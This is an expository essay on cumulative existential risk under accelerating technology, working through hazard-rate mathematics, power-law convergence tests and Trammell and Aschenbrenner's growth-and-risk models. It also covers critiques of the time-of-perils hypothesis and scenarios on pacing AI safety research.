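# Cumulative risk when technology accelerates and hazards follow power laws

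## Hazard rates, survival and finite cumulative risk

An existential catastrophe is the extinction of humanity or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. Nuclear weapons arguably introduced a risk of one, engineered pathogens may add to it, and other technologies, such as vaccines, may reduce it. Because humanity cannot recover from such a catastrophe, a civilization must avoid one every year to survive. If the yearly chance of catastrophe stays constant, however small, catastrophe is eventually certain. Long-run survival is possible only if the yearly chance declines fast enough that its sum over all future years is finite. Faster technological development can raise or lower that total because it changes both how long dangerous conditions last and how soon new ones arrive.

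Leopold Aschenbrenner began studying the link between growth and this kind of risk in 2019, as a summer research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. His first draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, went online that September. In a draft from early 2020, he described a "time of perils" in which humanity can already destroy itself but is not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. He concluded that faster growth during that period raises the risk at first but improves the odds of survival in the long run. However, he allowed that an eventual catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk rises steeply with the scale of the economy and research quickly runs into diminishing returns.

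The economist Philip Trammell later joined Aschenbrenner, and their *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) started again from a simpler model, which at first contains no economics, only a level of technology and a danger that depends on it. The philosopher David Thorstad had criticised the model in an earlier draft, and they write that they believe the new one is robust to his criticism. In a December 2025 revision under the same title, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) criticise a literature that treats stagnation as perfectly safe, and conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Two papers on the pacing of AI development, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) and Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), already use the revision's distinction between state risk, which accrues for as long as a technology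 level lasts, and transition risk, which comes from developing new technology.

### The hazard rate and the probability of survival

The hazard rate δ is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. For example, the hazard rate for the year 3000 is the risk to a civilization that has survived until then. The chance, as seen from today, that catastrophe will happen in that year is lower, because it could happen earlier.

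Let S(t) be the probability that civilization survives to date t, with S(0) = 1. During a short interval dt, catastrophe removes a fraction δ(t)dt of whatever probability of survival remains. So S changes at the rate dS/dt = −δ(t)S(t), and the solution is

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ δ(s) ds).

Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the graph of δ against time the hazard curve, and the whole area under it cumulative risk:

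X = ∫₀^∞ δ(t) dt.

The probability that the catastrophe never happens is then e^(−X), which is above zero if X is finite and zero if X is infinite. Survival here means escaping human-made catastrophes. The two economists leave out the natural extinction rate, which is far lower than the hazards they study.

Despite its name, X is the hazard accumulated over time, not a probability. In Gan's example, a constant hazard of 0.01 a month accumulates to 0.12 over a year, and the probability of catastrophe within that year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. The two numbers are close when the total is small, but the gap widens as it grows. A 75 percent probability of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or about 1.386, which exceeds the maximum probability of 1.

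The difference between the total hazard X and the probability of catastrophe is clearer over longer periods. If the hazard stays at 0.05 per century for forty centuries, X is 2, which can't be a probability. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−2), or about 86 percent. X is larger because it counts every century's hazard in full, even though civilization may not survive to face the later ones. X is better read as the average number of catastrophes we would expect if civilization could start afresh after each one and keep facing the same hazard at the same dates.

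### The convergence test for power laws

Hazards that fall as a power of time are a simple family in which both outcomes occur, a finite total and an infinite one. Let

δ(t) = δ̄(1+t)^(−κ),

where δ̄ is the hazard at the start and the exponent κ (kappa) sets how steeply it declines. With κ = 0 the hazard never changes. With κ = 1 it has halved after one unit of time, and with κ = 2 it has fallen to a quarter.

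Every worked example from here on uses a century as the unit of time and a starting hazard of δ̄ = 0.05 per century, or roughly 1 in 2,000 per year. This value is illustrative, not an empirical estimate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set the present hazard in their simulation about twice as high, at about 0.1 percent a year, to match a figure from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate economics.

Whether the total is finite depends on κ alone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state the rule in passing: for a hazard proportional to t^(−κ), cumulative risk is finite if and only if κ is greater than 1. The proof takes a few lines of calculus. For any κ other than 1, the risk accumulated up to date T is

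δ̄ · [1 − (1+T)^(1−κ)] / (κ−1).

If κ exceeds 1, the exponent 1 − κ is negative, so the term (1+T)^(1−κ) shrinks to zero as T grows, and the total settles at

X = δ̄/(κ−1).

If κ is below 1, the same term grows without limit, and so does the total. The formula doesn't apply at κ = 1, where it would divide by zero. The integral is then δ̄ ln(1+T), which also grows without limit, though very slowly.

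To see why the threshold is κ = 1, we can divide the future into periods in which (1+t) doubles, which are the first century, the next two, the next four, and so on. Each period lasts twice as long as the one before, but the hazard at corresponding points is lower by a factor of 2^κ, so the risk in each period is 2^(1−κ) times the risk in the previous one. With κ = 2, the periods contribute 0.025, 0.0125, 0.00625, and so on, and the sum approaches 0.05. With κ = 1, the longer duration exactly cancels the lower hazard, so every period contributes about 0.035 and the sum grows without limit.

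The table gives the probability of survival to various dates, from the formulas above and a starting hazard of 0.05 per century.

| Exponent κ | 1,000 years | 100,000 years | 100 million years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 79.3% | 4.7% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 88.7% | 70.8% | 50.1% | 0 |
| 1.1 | 89.9% | 77.9% | 68.8% | 60.7% |
| 1.5 | 93.3% | 90.8% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| 2 | 95.6% | 95.1% | 95.1% | 95.1% |

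The row for κ = 1 is the boundary case. Putting the logarithm into the survival formula gives

S(t) = (1+t)^(−δ̄),

so survival itself follows a power law and declines toward zero. The hazard falls for ever in this case, and approaches zero, and catastrophe is still certain in the long run. A falling hazard is necessary, in a loose sense, but it is not enough. Nor does a safer start help: with δ̄ a tenth as large, the decline in S(t) takes vastly longer and ends in the same place. Trammell and Aschenbrenner run into this boundary in their own economic model, where one borderline set of preferences leads a planner to bring the hazard down in proportion to 1/t. Long-run survival then has probability zero.

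As κ rises from 1, the probability of surviving for ever increases continuously from zero. At κ = 1.01, the total is finite but equals 5, so the probability is about 0.7 percent. The convergence test shows whether long-run survival is possible, and how likely it is depends on the size of X.

The test also depends only on the distant future. Any finite stretch of time adds a finite amount to X as long as the hazard stays finite. If a hazard rises for five centuries and then falls as a power law, the exponent of that later decline determines whether it passes. The early centuries still add to X, and may account for most of it.

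The common test for finite cumulative risk, that the hazard falls "faster than 1/t", is correct for pure powers of t but not for all hazards. For instance, a hazard proportional to 1/(t ln t) at late dates falls slightly faster than 1/t but still adds up to infinity. An exponentially declining hazard, δ̄e^(−rt), adds up to the finite total δ̄/r for any positive rate r.

The unit of time affects the total but not the test. The 1 in (1+t) stands for one century, so the hazard takes on the order of a century to fall noticeably. If t were counted in years with the same starting danger, the hazard would fall by half or more within the first year, and with κ = 2 the total would be 0.0005 instead of 0.05. With an explicit timescale τ, the hazard is δ̄(1+t/τ)^(−κ), and the total for κ above 1 is δ̄τ/(κ−1).

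Power laws are better known in the study of disasters for describing the sizes of events. Researchers who work on earthquakes or wars often fit a power law in which the share of events larger than x falls as x^(−a). The exponent a describes how severe an event is likely to be if it occurs. It doesn't describe whether events become rarer over time; earthquakes could follow the same size law forever at a constant rate. The two uses of power laws are easy to confuse because they involve similar calculus (the average size is finite only if a exceeds 1). Existential catastrophe has no distribution of sizes to fit, since the loss is total by definition. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a related distinction between their model and the work of Martin and Pindyck, who study catastrophes equivalent to a proportional cut in consumption.

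### Technology paths and acceleration

The hazard above falls with calendar time, so studying the effect of faster development also requires a path for technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let a single number A(t) stand for the overall level of technology at date t. It covers both dangerous and protective capabilities, so a given level may include a widespread ability to engineer pathogens as well as the ability to detect new diseases and develop vaccines. Speeding up A therefore speeds up all of these capabilities in proportion. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that a government might do better by promoting vaccines and discouraging the engineering of pathogens, but this would change the direction of technology rather than its speed.

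A power-law technology path has the form

A(t) = (1+t)^k,

with the level set at 1 at the start and a positive path exponent k. With k = 1, technology rises by the same amount every century. With k = 2 the increments grow. The proportional growth rate is k/(1+t), which declines over time, so any such path eventually falls behind steady exponential growth, the usual assumption in economics. The attraction of the form is that a power of a power is again a power. If the hazard is proportional to some power of A, then along this path it is also a power of (1+t), and the convergence test applies directly.

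Trammell and Aschenbrenner define an acceleration as faster movement through some range of technology levels. They measure speed at each level of technology rather than at each date. A temporary acceleration covers a bounded range, and beyond that range technology moves through each level at its baseline speed. In a permanent acceleration, technology moves through every level faster than on the baseline from some level onward.

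A temporary acceleration permanently changes when technology reaches later levels. On a baseline with k = 1, technology takes a century to go from level 2 to level 3. If its speed doubles over that stretch only, it reaches level 3 after 150 years instead of 200, and every later level fifty years early. In the extreme case, technology jumps across the range at once, which amounts to a leap forward in time. If technology instead gets a brief boost and then drops back to its old path, later dates don't change.

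Raising the path exponent from k to a higher value k̃ permanently accelerates technology. On a power-law path the speed at level A is kA^(1−1/k), which increases with k at every level from 1 upward. At level 4, the speed is 1 per century with k = 1 and 4 per century with k = 2. The faster path's lead also keeps growing. It reaches level 4 after one century instead of three, and level 100 after nine centuries instead of ninety-nine.

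## When danger depends only on the level of technology

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's first model, the hazard rate at any date depends only on the level of technology at that date, so δ(t) = δ(A(t)). A given level is equally dangerous whether civilization reaches it in 2050 or in 2500. All of the danger is therefore state risk, which Gan compares to the danger of each day spent high on a mountain.

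Trammell and Aschenbrenner place few restrictions on the function δ(A). It must be positive at every level of technology and have no sudden jumps, but it can rise, fall, or rise and then fall. Technology must keep advancing and eventually pass any given level.

### Adding up risk by technology level

Because technology only moves forward, it crosses each level exactly once, so we can add up the risk by level of technology rather than by date.

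Take a thin slice of technology levels of width dA. If technology is moving at speed Ȧ = dA/dt, it crosses the slice in a time dt = dA/Ȧ. The hazard during that time is δ(A), so the slice adds δ(A)dA/Ȧ to cumulative risk. Adding up all the slices gives

X = ∫₀^∞ δ(A(t)) dt = ∫ from A(0) to ∞ of [δ(A)/Ȧ] dA,

where Ȧ in the second integral is the speed of technology as it passes level A.

In the earlier example, technology took a century to go from level 2 to level 3, or fifty years at double speed. If the hazard is 0.05 per century throughout that range, the range adds 0.05 to X at the original speed. At double speed it adds 0.025, because civilization faces the same hazard for half as long.

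A slower path passes through the same dangerous levels, but reaches them later and stays at them longer. Gan makes the same argument about AI, where spreading the same capability gains over more months adds months of state hazard. Only a complete halt would avoid the levels ahead, and it would leave civilization at its current level forever.

### The minimum speed

Now let the hazard be a power of technology,

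δ(A) = δ̄A^α.

Doubling technology multiplies the hazard by 2^α. If the technology exponent α is −0.5, technology has to quadruple for the hazard to halve. Along the path A = (1+t)^k, the hazard at date t is

δ(t) = δ̄(1+t)^(αk).

This is the hazard from the convergence test, with κ = −αk. Cumulative risk is therefore finite if and only if −αk exceeds 1, in which case

X = δ̄/(−αk − 1).

When α is negative, the condition becomes k > 1/|α|. Technology must therefore grow faster than time raised to the power 1/|α|, or catastrophe is certain even though every advance makes the world safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner keep δ(A) general at this point, but this threshold comes from putting power laws into their model.

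With α = −0.5 the minimum is k = 2. The table uses the same starting hazard as before, 0.05 per century.

| Path exponent k | Years to reach level 100 | Exponent of decline, −αk | Cumulative risk X | Survival for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2,054 | 0.75 | infinite | 0 |
| 2 | 900 | 1 | infinite | 0 |
| 2.5 | 531 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 81.9% |
| 3 | 364 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 90.5% |
| 4 | 216 | 2 | 0.05 | 95.1% |

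The hazard at level 100 is a tenth of its starting value on all five paths. The paths differ only in how long civilization spends at each level.

The threshold depends on how the hazard and the time taken change with each doubling of technology. Each doubling cuts the hazard by 29 percent but takes longer than the last. With k = 1.5 it takes 59 percent longer, so every doubling adds about 12 percent more risk than the one before, and the total grows without limit. With k = 2 it takes 41 percent longer, which exactly offsets the lower hazard. With k = 3 it takes only 26 percent longer. The first doubling then adds 0.0109 to cumulative risk, each later one adds about 11 percent less than the one before, and the sum is 0.1.

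Accelerating from k = 1.5 to k = 1.9 therefore leaves the probability of surviving forever at zero, while accelerating from 1.5 to 3 raises it to about 90 percent. Going from 3 to 4 adds less than five percentage points.

Neither exponent means much alone, because technology has no natural unit. If we measured it by A² instead of A, k would double and α would halve, but their product would stay the same. To tell whether we are above the minimum speed, we need to estimate both how fast technology grows and how the hazard responds to the same measure of technology.

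### Exponential growth, logarithmic growth and stagnation

If technology grows exponentially, with A = e^(gt), the minimum speed disappears. The hazard declines exponentially too, and

X = δ̄/(|α|g),

which is finite for any negative α and any positive growth rate g. At 2 percent a year (g = 2 per century) and α = −0.5, X is 0.05 and the probability of survival is about 95 percent. But if α is only −0.01, X is 2.5 and the probability of survival is about 8 percent.

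Logarithmic growth is at the other extreme. Let A = 1 + ln(1+t). Technology reaches level 2 after 172 years, level 3 after 639 and level 4 after about 1,900, and each further level takes about 2.7 times as long as the one before. No negative value of α can offset this. Even with α = −10, where the first doubling of technology cuts the hazard by a factor of about a thousand, the risk per level falls only until technology reaches level 10, about 810,000 years from now. After that the risk per level rises, so the total is infinite.

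If α is zero or positive, cumulative risk is infinite on any path that continues forever, because the hazard never falls below its starting value. The speed of growth makes no difference when α = 0, but when α is positive, faster growth brings higher hazards sooner.

Permanent stagnation also gives an infinite total, whatever the value of α, because the hazard stays constant and positive. If technology stopped today, with the hazard at 0.05 per century, the chance of catastrophe would reach one half after about 1,400 years. If it stopped at level 100 with α = −0.5, that would take about 14,000 years. Stopping later would delay catastrophe in this example, but the probability of surviving forever is zero in both cases.

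Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard may have been much lower then, but civilization would have to go through the past century's nuclear standoffs, polluting industrializations and biotechnological hazards again. With enough repetitions, one would presumably end in catastrophe. They write in the revised paper that stagnation is safe "only if the current technology state poses no such risks" (quoted in 2PM's *Strategy*, 2026).

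In this argument, stagnation means a halt in A, which includes protective technology. A society that stopped developing weapons but kept getting better at preventing their use would not be stagnating in this sense. A model in which safety can improve independently of technology gives different answers.

### The effect of a permanent acceleration

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's conclusion doesn't depend on power laws. A permanent acceleration lowers δ(A)/Ȧ at every level of technology from some point onward and leaves it unchanged at earlier levels. Cumulative risk therefore falls if it was finite, and may become finite if it was infinite, as in the move from k = 1.5 to k = 3. This means a permanent acceleration can make long-run survival possible and never makes it less likely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner credit the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord with making the underlying point informally.

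This holds even if the next few technology levels are more dangerous than the present one, because a slower civilization would pass through the same levels and spend longer at them. In that case, acceleration raises the hazard in the short run, and people living through it might reasonably feel that growth is making the world less safe.

But the guarantee applies only to survival for ever. If α = 1, so that the hazard rises in proportion to technology, and k goes from 1 to 2, the probability of surviving for ever is zero on both paths. But catastrophe becomes more likely than not after about 250 years instead of about 440. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge in their slides that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down.

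For anyone who cares only about surviving forever, the argument seems to show that faster progress can't hurt. Speed helps if advanced technology eventually makes the world safe, and makes no difference otherwise. 2PM, a business newsletter, generalizes this into advice that risk "is outrun", but a civilization can outrun a risk only if some higher level of technology is safer, and nothing in the model so far is a reason to think so.

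### The time-of-perils hypothesis

The time-of-perils hypothesis is the view that danger is high now but will fall if we survive the next stretch of history. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined technological civilizations on many worlds discovering how to destroy themselves. Some would limit what they allowed and survive, while others would perish. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that if the hazard is high today, we can hope for a long future only if this hypothesis is true.

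The most sustained criticism of this idea is Thorstad's *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022). Its subject is the value of reducing existential risk, not growth. Many philosophers believe that value is astronomical, but Thorstad found that high estimates of the risk count against this belief. If the risk is 20 percent in every century, we can expect only about four more centuries, so preventing a catastrophe in this one secures little. Philosophers who believe both that the risk is high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable need to assume that it will later become very low.

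To see how much they need, Thorstad supposes that a perilous period lasts N centuries with risk r in each, after which the risk falls to a lower constant level. The chance of surviving the period is (1−r)^N. If r is 20 percent, that chance is about 33 percent for five centuries, 11 percent for ten, and 1 percent for twenty. He concludes that the period must be short and the later risk very low. Harris (2023) summarizes Thorstad's argument in *Summary* and puts the requirement at fewer than fifty centuries of peril, followed by a risk below 1 percent per century.

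Thorstad argues that nobody has given a good reason to expect such a drop. Some people commonly suggest that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power, either because countries learn to coordinate or because governments become more patient. Harris reports that Thorstad doubts coordination would lower the risk enough, since single countries already contain 15 percent of the world's population, or that any government will be much more patient than its average voter. Others suggest that settling other planets will protect us. Thorstad replies that this would help with some risks but probably not with engineered pathogens or misaligned AI, which worry people most. He thinks the best argument is that richer societies will pay for more safety, but he doesn't find that convincing either. In 2022 he called the hypothesis "probably false". In the later journal version, *High risk, low reward*,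 he says more cautiously that it is "not well supported".

Trammell and Aschenbrenner largely agree with him about the evidence. They write that if technology has raised the hazard so far, the hope that this will reverse "may seem naive". They also write that the case for acceleration in their first model rests on "blind hope". Their own reason for optimism, the effect of wealth, requires a model that includes consumption and policy.

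Some readers think Thorstad passed over the best reason for the hypothesis. In the comments on Harris's summary, Larks objected that most people who believe in a time of perils do so because of advanced AI, which might manage all the other risks, and that Thorstad set this possibility aside in a footnote. titotal replied that the idea is popular in a few subcultures and severely unproven, but came to agree that it deserved more than a footnote. Wei Dai argued more generally that once a civilization has developed nearly all the technology it ever will, new inventions can no longer take it by surprise, and it can build defences against every known threat. For the risk to stay at 10 percent a century, there would have to be some threat with no defence, or with a defence too costly to build. He put the chance that such a threat exists at perhaps 20 percent.

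Wei Dai's argument is a good reason to expect a lower hazard, but long-run survival in the model requires the hazard to keep falling toward zero. Technology has no ceiling in the model, so a civilization that has finished inventing counts as stagnating at a very high level. If any hazard remains at that level, however small, cumulative risk is infinite. Cumulative risk is also infinite under Thorstad's version of the time-of-perils hypothesis, in which the later risk is low but constant. At 0.1 percent per century, civilization could expect to last about another 100,000 years after the perilous period, but its chance of lasting forever would be zero.

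In practice the gap may not matter much. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the risk of human extinction from natural catastrophes is below one in 870,000 per year, and a human-made hazard well below the natural rate would do little to shorten our future. Acceleration could still help if the perilous period is a range of technology levels. At a 20 percent risk per century, crossing that range in five centuries instead of ten raises the chance of reaching the safer era from 11 percent to 33 percent.

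Thorstad's doubt matters more, because it is about whether the safer era exists at all. Suppose we think there is a 10 percent chance that α is −0.5, and otherwise expect technology never to make the world safer. An acceleration from k = 2.5 to k = 3 would raise the probability of surviving for ever from 81.9 to 90.5 percent in the favourable case, but by less than one percentage point overall. In the other 90 percent of cases there would be no long-run gain, and if higher technology is more dangerous, catastrophe would come sooner.

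## When safety improves on its own schedule

The argument for acceleration depends on the assumption that a given level of technology is equally dangerous whenever civilization reaches it. That may be wrong, because some protections improve with time rather than with technology. Diplomats may need decades to negotiate treaties that rival countries trust, however fast technology advances. A civilization that learned to engineer pathogens in 2050 would then have weaker institutions to control them than one that learned in 2500. The faster civilization would spend less time at each dangerous level of technology, but it would face more risk per year there.

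Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge in their 2024 paper that their first result applies only to a "perfectly balanced acceleration" of everything that affects the hazard rate. They give a short example in which an unbalanced acceleration makes catastrophe certain.

### The counterexample

In their example, the hazard rate is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor x:

δ(t) = A(t)·x(t), with x(t) = (1+t)^(−2).

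In this case, every advance in technology makes the world more dangerous, and only time makes it safer. The safety factor falls to a quarter after one century and to a hundredth after nine, whatever happens to technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that x could stand for policies and tools that get better at promoting safety over time and don't depend on the technology that society is accelerating.

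If technology follows the path A = (1+t)^k, the hazard is (1+t)^(k−2). It declines with exponent 2 − k, so by the convergence test cumulative risk is finite only if k is below 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare a baseline with k below 1 to an accelerated path with k̃ above 1. Cumulative risk is infinite on the accelerated path, so the acceleration lowers the probability of surviving forever from a positive value to zero.

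The comparison omits k = 1, where the hazard falls in proportion to 1/(1+t). The cumulative hazard is infinite in this case too, so the chance of surviving forever is zero. That chance is positive only when k is greater than 1.

Suppose the hazard in the example starts at 0.05 per century. With k = 0.5, X is 0.1 and the probability of surviving forever is about 90 percent. With k = 2, technology becomes more dangerous exactly as fast as safety improves, so the hazard stays at 0.05 per century forever and catastrophe is certain.

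Comparing these two paths at the same level of technology shows what went wrong with the earlier argument. The slow path reaches level 4 after 1,500 years and the fast path after 100. The fast path moves through that level 32 times as quickly, but the hazard there is 64 times as high because safety has had 1,400 fewer years to improve. Level 4 therefore adds twice as much risk on the fast path, and level 100 adds 250 times as much. The fast path adds less risk only below about level 2.5.

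The example proves only that acceleration can be fatal. In their slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe the effect of acceleration as ambiguous when safety policy follows a fixed path. Whether acceleration raises or lowers cumulative risk depends on the exponents.

### The general threshold

The rule for other exponents isn't in their paper, but it takes only one more step. Let

δ(t) = δ̄A^α(1+t)^(−b),

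where α is again the technology exponent and b is the safety-schedule exponent, the power at which the hazard falls with calendar time at a fixed level of technology. Along the path A = (1+t)^k, the hazard becomes δ̄(1+t)^(αk−b). It declines with exponent b − αk, so cumulative risk is finite if and only if b − αk exceeds 1, in which case

X = δ̄/(b − αk − 1).

Time contributes b to the decline and technology contributes −αk, and their sum, b − αk, must exceed 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexample has α = 1 and b = 2. If b = 0, the formula reduces to the one for a hazard that depends only on technology.

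| Technology exponent | Safety schedule | Speeds that give a finite X | Effect of a higher k while X is finite |
|---|---|---|---|
| α > 0 | b > 1 | k below (b−1)/α | X rises |
| α > 0 | b ≤ 1 | none | no finite case |
| α = 0 | b > 1 | every speed | none |
| α = 0 | b ≤ 1 | none | no finite case |
| α < 0 | b > 1 | every speed, even k = 0 | X falls |
| α < 0 | b = 1 | every k above 0 | X falls |
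| α < 0 | b < 1 | k above (b−1)/α | X falls |

When technology is dangerous on balance and b exceeds 1, (b−1)/α is a maximum speed. This maximum is 1 in the counterexample, but it would be 0.5 if the hazard rose with the square of technology instead (α = 2).

When technology is protective on balance and b is below 1, the same expression gives a minimum speed. With α = −0.5 and no safety schedule, the minimum is k = 2, as before. A schedule with b = 0.5 lowers it to 1, and with b = 1 any growth is enough. The exponent b can be negative if treaties lapse or officials forget the last near-disaster. With b = −0.5, the minimum speed rises to 3.

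Stagnation is no longer always fatal. If technology stops at its starting level, the hazard still falls as (1+t)^(−b), and the cumulative hazard is δ̄/(b−1) for any b above 1. With b = 2 and the usual starting hazard, a stagnant civilization has a 95 percent chance of surviving forever.

When α is positive, a maximum speed exists only if b exceeds 1, which is also the condition for surviving stagnation. So in this model, acceleration can destroy our long-run prospects only if safety would improve fast enough for us to survive if technology stopped advancing. If b is 1 or less and technology is dangerous on balance, slowing down delays catastrophe but doesn't prevent it.

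### Exponential growth

If technology grows exponentially and α is positive, no power-law safety schedule can keep up. With A = e^(gt), the hazard is

δ(t) = δ̄e^(αgt)(1+t)^(−b).

It falls only until 1+t reaches b/(αg) and then rises without limit. A larger b delays the rise but can't prevent it, because an exponential eventually outgrows any power.

The reversal can come after a long period of apparent success. With an extremely strong schedule (b = 10), α = 1 and growth of 2 percent a year, the hazard falls by a factor of more than 3,000 over the first four centuries, and someone living then could reasonably conclude that the danger was over. But the hazard returns to its starting value after about 1,330 years, and by year 1,600 it is around 2 per century, a level at which civilization would probably not last another hundred years.

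To offset exponential growth, safety has to improve exponentially too. If the safety factor is e^(−st), cumulative risk is finite when s exceeds αg, and it equals δ̄/(s − αg). With α = 1 and growth of 2 percent a year, safety measures would have to indefinitely cut the hazard at any given level of technology by more than 2 percent a year.

The result also depends on danger rising as a power of technology. If danger rose only with the logarithm of technology, exponential growth would raise it linearly over time, and a power-law schedule with b above 2 would be enough.

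### Survival near the maximum speed

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, the probability of survival declines continuously as speed increases, with no sudden drop at the maximum speed. The table uses their exponents, α = 1 and b = 2, with a starting hazard of 0.05 per century.

| Path exponent k | Cumulative risk X | Survival for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 95.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 90.5% |
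| 0.8 | 0.25 | 77.9% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 60.7% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36.8% |
| 0.99 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 1 or more | infinite | 0 |

Accelerating from k = 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the chance of survival by 30 percentage points without reaching the maximum speed. Accelerating from 0.99 to 1.01 crosses that maximum but lowers the chance by less than one point, because it is already close to zero at 0.99. Even over the first thousand years, the chances of survival at 0.99 and 1.01 differ by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

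The decline is more abrupt when the starting hazard is lower. At a hazard of 0.05 per century, the probability of surviving forever falls to one half at k = 0.93. At 0.005 per century, it stays above one half until k = 0.993. The maximum speed is the same in both cases, but a safer civilization can get closer to it before its probability of survival drops much.

Near the threshold, small errors in the exponents matter a great deal. Suppose k is 0.9 and our best estimate of b is 2, which gives a 61 percent chance. If b is really 2.1, the chance is 78 percent. If it is 1.9, the maximum speed is 0.9 and the chance is zero.

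### What could improve with time alone

Treaties and institutions are the most likely to improve on their own schedule. Countries build trust by keeping agreements for years, and faster computers do little to speed this up. Regulators learn from accidents, courts settle disputes one at a time, and some research has to wait for slow evidence, such as the long-term effects of a vaccine.

But b above 1 is a demanding requirement. With b = 2 and technology frozen, the hazard would have to fall to a ten-thousandth of its starting value after 9,900 years, and keep falling. A treaty system that fails at a low but constant rate doesn't meet this requirement, because it lowers δ̄ but leaves b at zero. Institutions can improve a great deal over a century without becoming ever more reliable, and I know of no institution old enough to show that such continual improvement is possible.

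Safeguards can also get worse. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, an essay on technological risk, criticises the assumption that if technology stayed the same, society would too. A halt in technological progress might give governments time to build better safeguards, or it might cause poverty and conflict that destroy existing ones. Both the sign and the size of b under stagnation are therefore uncertain.

Safety research is easier to model. In Gan's main scenario for AI, a lab that devotes a fixed share of its computing power to safety adds to its safety knowledge at a constant monthly rate, regardless of how capable its models are. Each month of research cuts the hazard of every later model by 8.3 percent. These cuts compound exponentially, so in the long run their effect is stronger than any power law.

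Safety research still falls behind, even at full speed. Gan's scenario covers the eighteen months between the automation of AI coding and AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. Without safety research, the hazard would rise about 1,200-fold over that period. The research done during that time cuts the final hazard by a factor of less than five.

Gan's companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), uses the same constant rate to study a pause in development. The danger from existing models continues during the pause but falls as safety knowledge grows, as it does under stagnation with a positive b. A year of research cuts the hazard of every later model to about 36 percent of what it would have been.

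Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on when it comes. Gan shows that a short pause lowers total risk when the rate of learning, multiplied by the hazard still ahead, exceeds the current hazard, provided development then resumes along its original path. At the start of his scenario, a one-month pause reduces cumulative hazard by 0.117. From about month 16 onward, a pause adds risk because the current model is already dangerous and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

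These numbers illustrate the mechanism but are weak evidence about its size. Gan chose the 8.3 percent figure to match a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that strict safety rules would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. He points out that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard, and the amount could reverse his results. For example, he considers a rule that reserves computing power for customers and safety work, which stretches the eighteen months to thirty. The rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing, but lowers it by between 15 and 71 points across ten sets of assumptions about how safety research works.

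### When technology speeds up safety

Few protections are completely independent of technology. Inspectors use satellites to verify treaties, and researchers use gene sequencers to develop vaccines. In the abstract of their revised paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give "technological solutions" as one of two ways development can lower risk when dangerous technology already exists. An acceleration would make these solutions arrive sooner too.

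We can add this to the counterexample with one more exponent. Suppose the safety factor still falls as (1+t)^(−b) on the baseline path, but a share θ (theta) of that exponent comes from technology and the rest from time. The safety factor is then

x = (1+t)^(−(1−θ)b) · A^(−θb/k).

On the baseline this is the same as before. If the path exponent rises to k̃, the part that depends on technology speeds up in proportion, and the hazard declines with exponent

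(1−θ)b + θbk̃/k − αk̃.

Setting θ = 0 gives the original counterexample. With θ = 1, all protections depend on technology, and acceleration can only help if the baseline total is finite. The table starts from k = 0.5, where the probability of surviving forever is 90.5 percent for every θ, and shows the effect of accelerating to k̃ = 2.

| Share of safety from technology, θ | Maximum speed | Survival for ever at k̃ = 2 |
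|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 77.9% |
| 0.25 | none | 90.5% |
| 0.5 | none | 97.5% |
| 1 | none | 99.0% |

There is no maximum speed once θ reaches αk/b, which is only a quarter here. At that value, faster technology improves protection as much as it increases danger, and above it, acceleration makes civilization safer. The counterexample therefore works only if most of the improvement in safety is independent of technology, at least on this baseline. On a baseline closer to the threshold, with k = 0.9, the critical share is 45 percent.

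A fixed delay has a much weaker effect than a separate schedule. Suppose legislators always respond to technology thirty years late, but respond fully when they do. At 2 percent growth, they are writing rules for technology about 45 percent less advanced than what exists. That multiplies the hazard by a constant, which raises cumulative risk but can't make it infinite. On a power-law path, the effect of the delay eventually becomes negligible. Acceleration can turn a finite total into an infinite one only if protection falls further and further behind.

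### Developing protective technologies first

We can speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, an approach called differential technological development. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of promoting vaccines while discouraging the engineering of pathogens. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* treats this approach as an alternative both to accelerating through the time of perils and to shutting development down.

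*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) points out that policy can direct effort toward other goals instead of accelerating science, without slowing science down. It also describes economic models by Charles Jones and by Aschenbrenner in which inventors choose between conventional and safety technology. In such models, moving inventors to safety technology changes the balance between the two, but a general slowdown might not.

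Suppose dangerous technology grows as (1+t)^p and protective technology as (1+t)^q, and the hazard is δ̄ times the ratio of dangerous to protective technology. Cumulative risk is then finite if q − p exceeds 1. With p = 1, q = 2.5 and δ̄ = 0.05, the hazard falls as (1+t)^−1.5 and the probability of surviving forever is 90.5 percent.

Doubling both exponents raises this to 97.5 percent, because it also doubles the gap between them. Doubling only p cuts it to zero. Raising only q, from 2.5 to 3.5, gives 96.7 percent. Speeding up everything therefore does slightly better here than speeding up protection alone, but only if protection keeps pace. Raising q alone lowers the risk whether or not the dangerous technology speeds up later.

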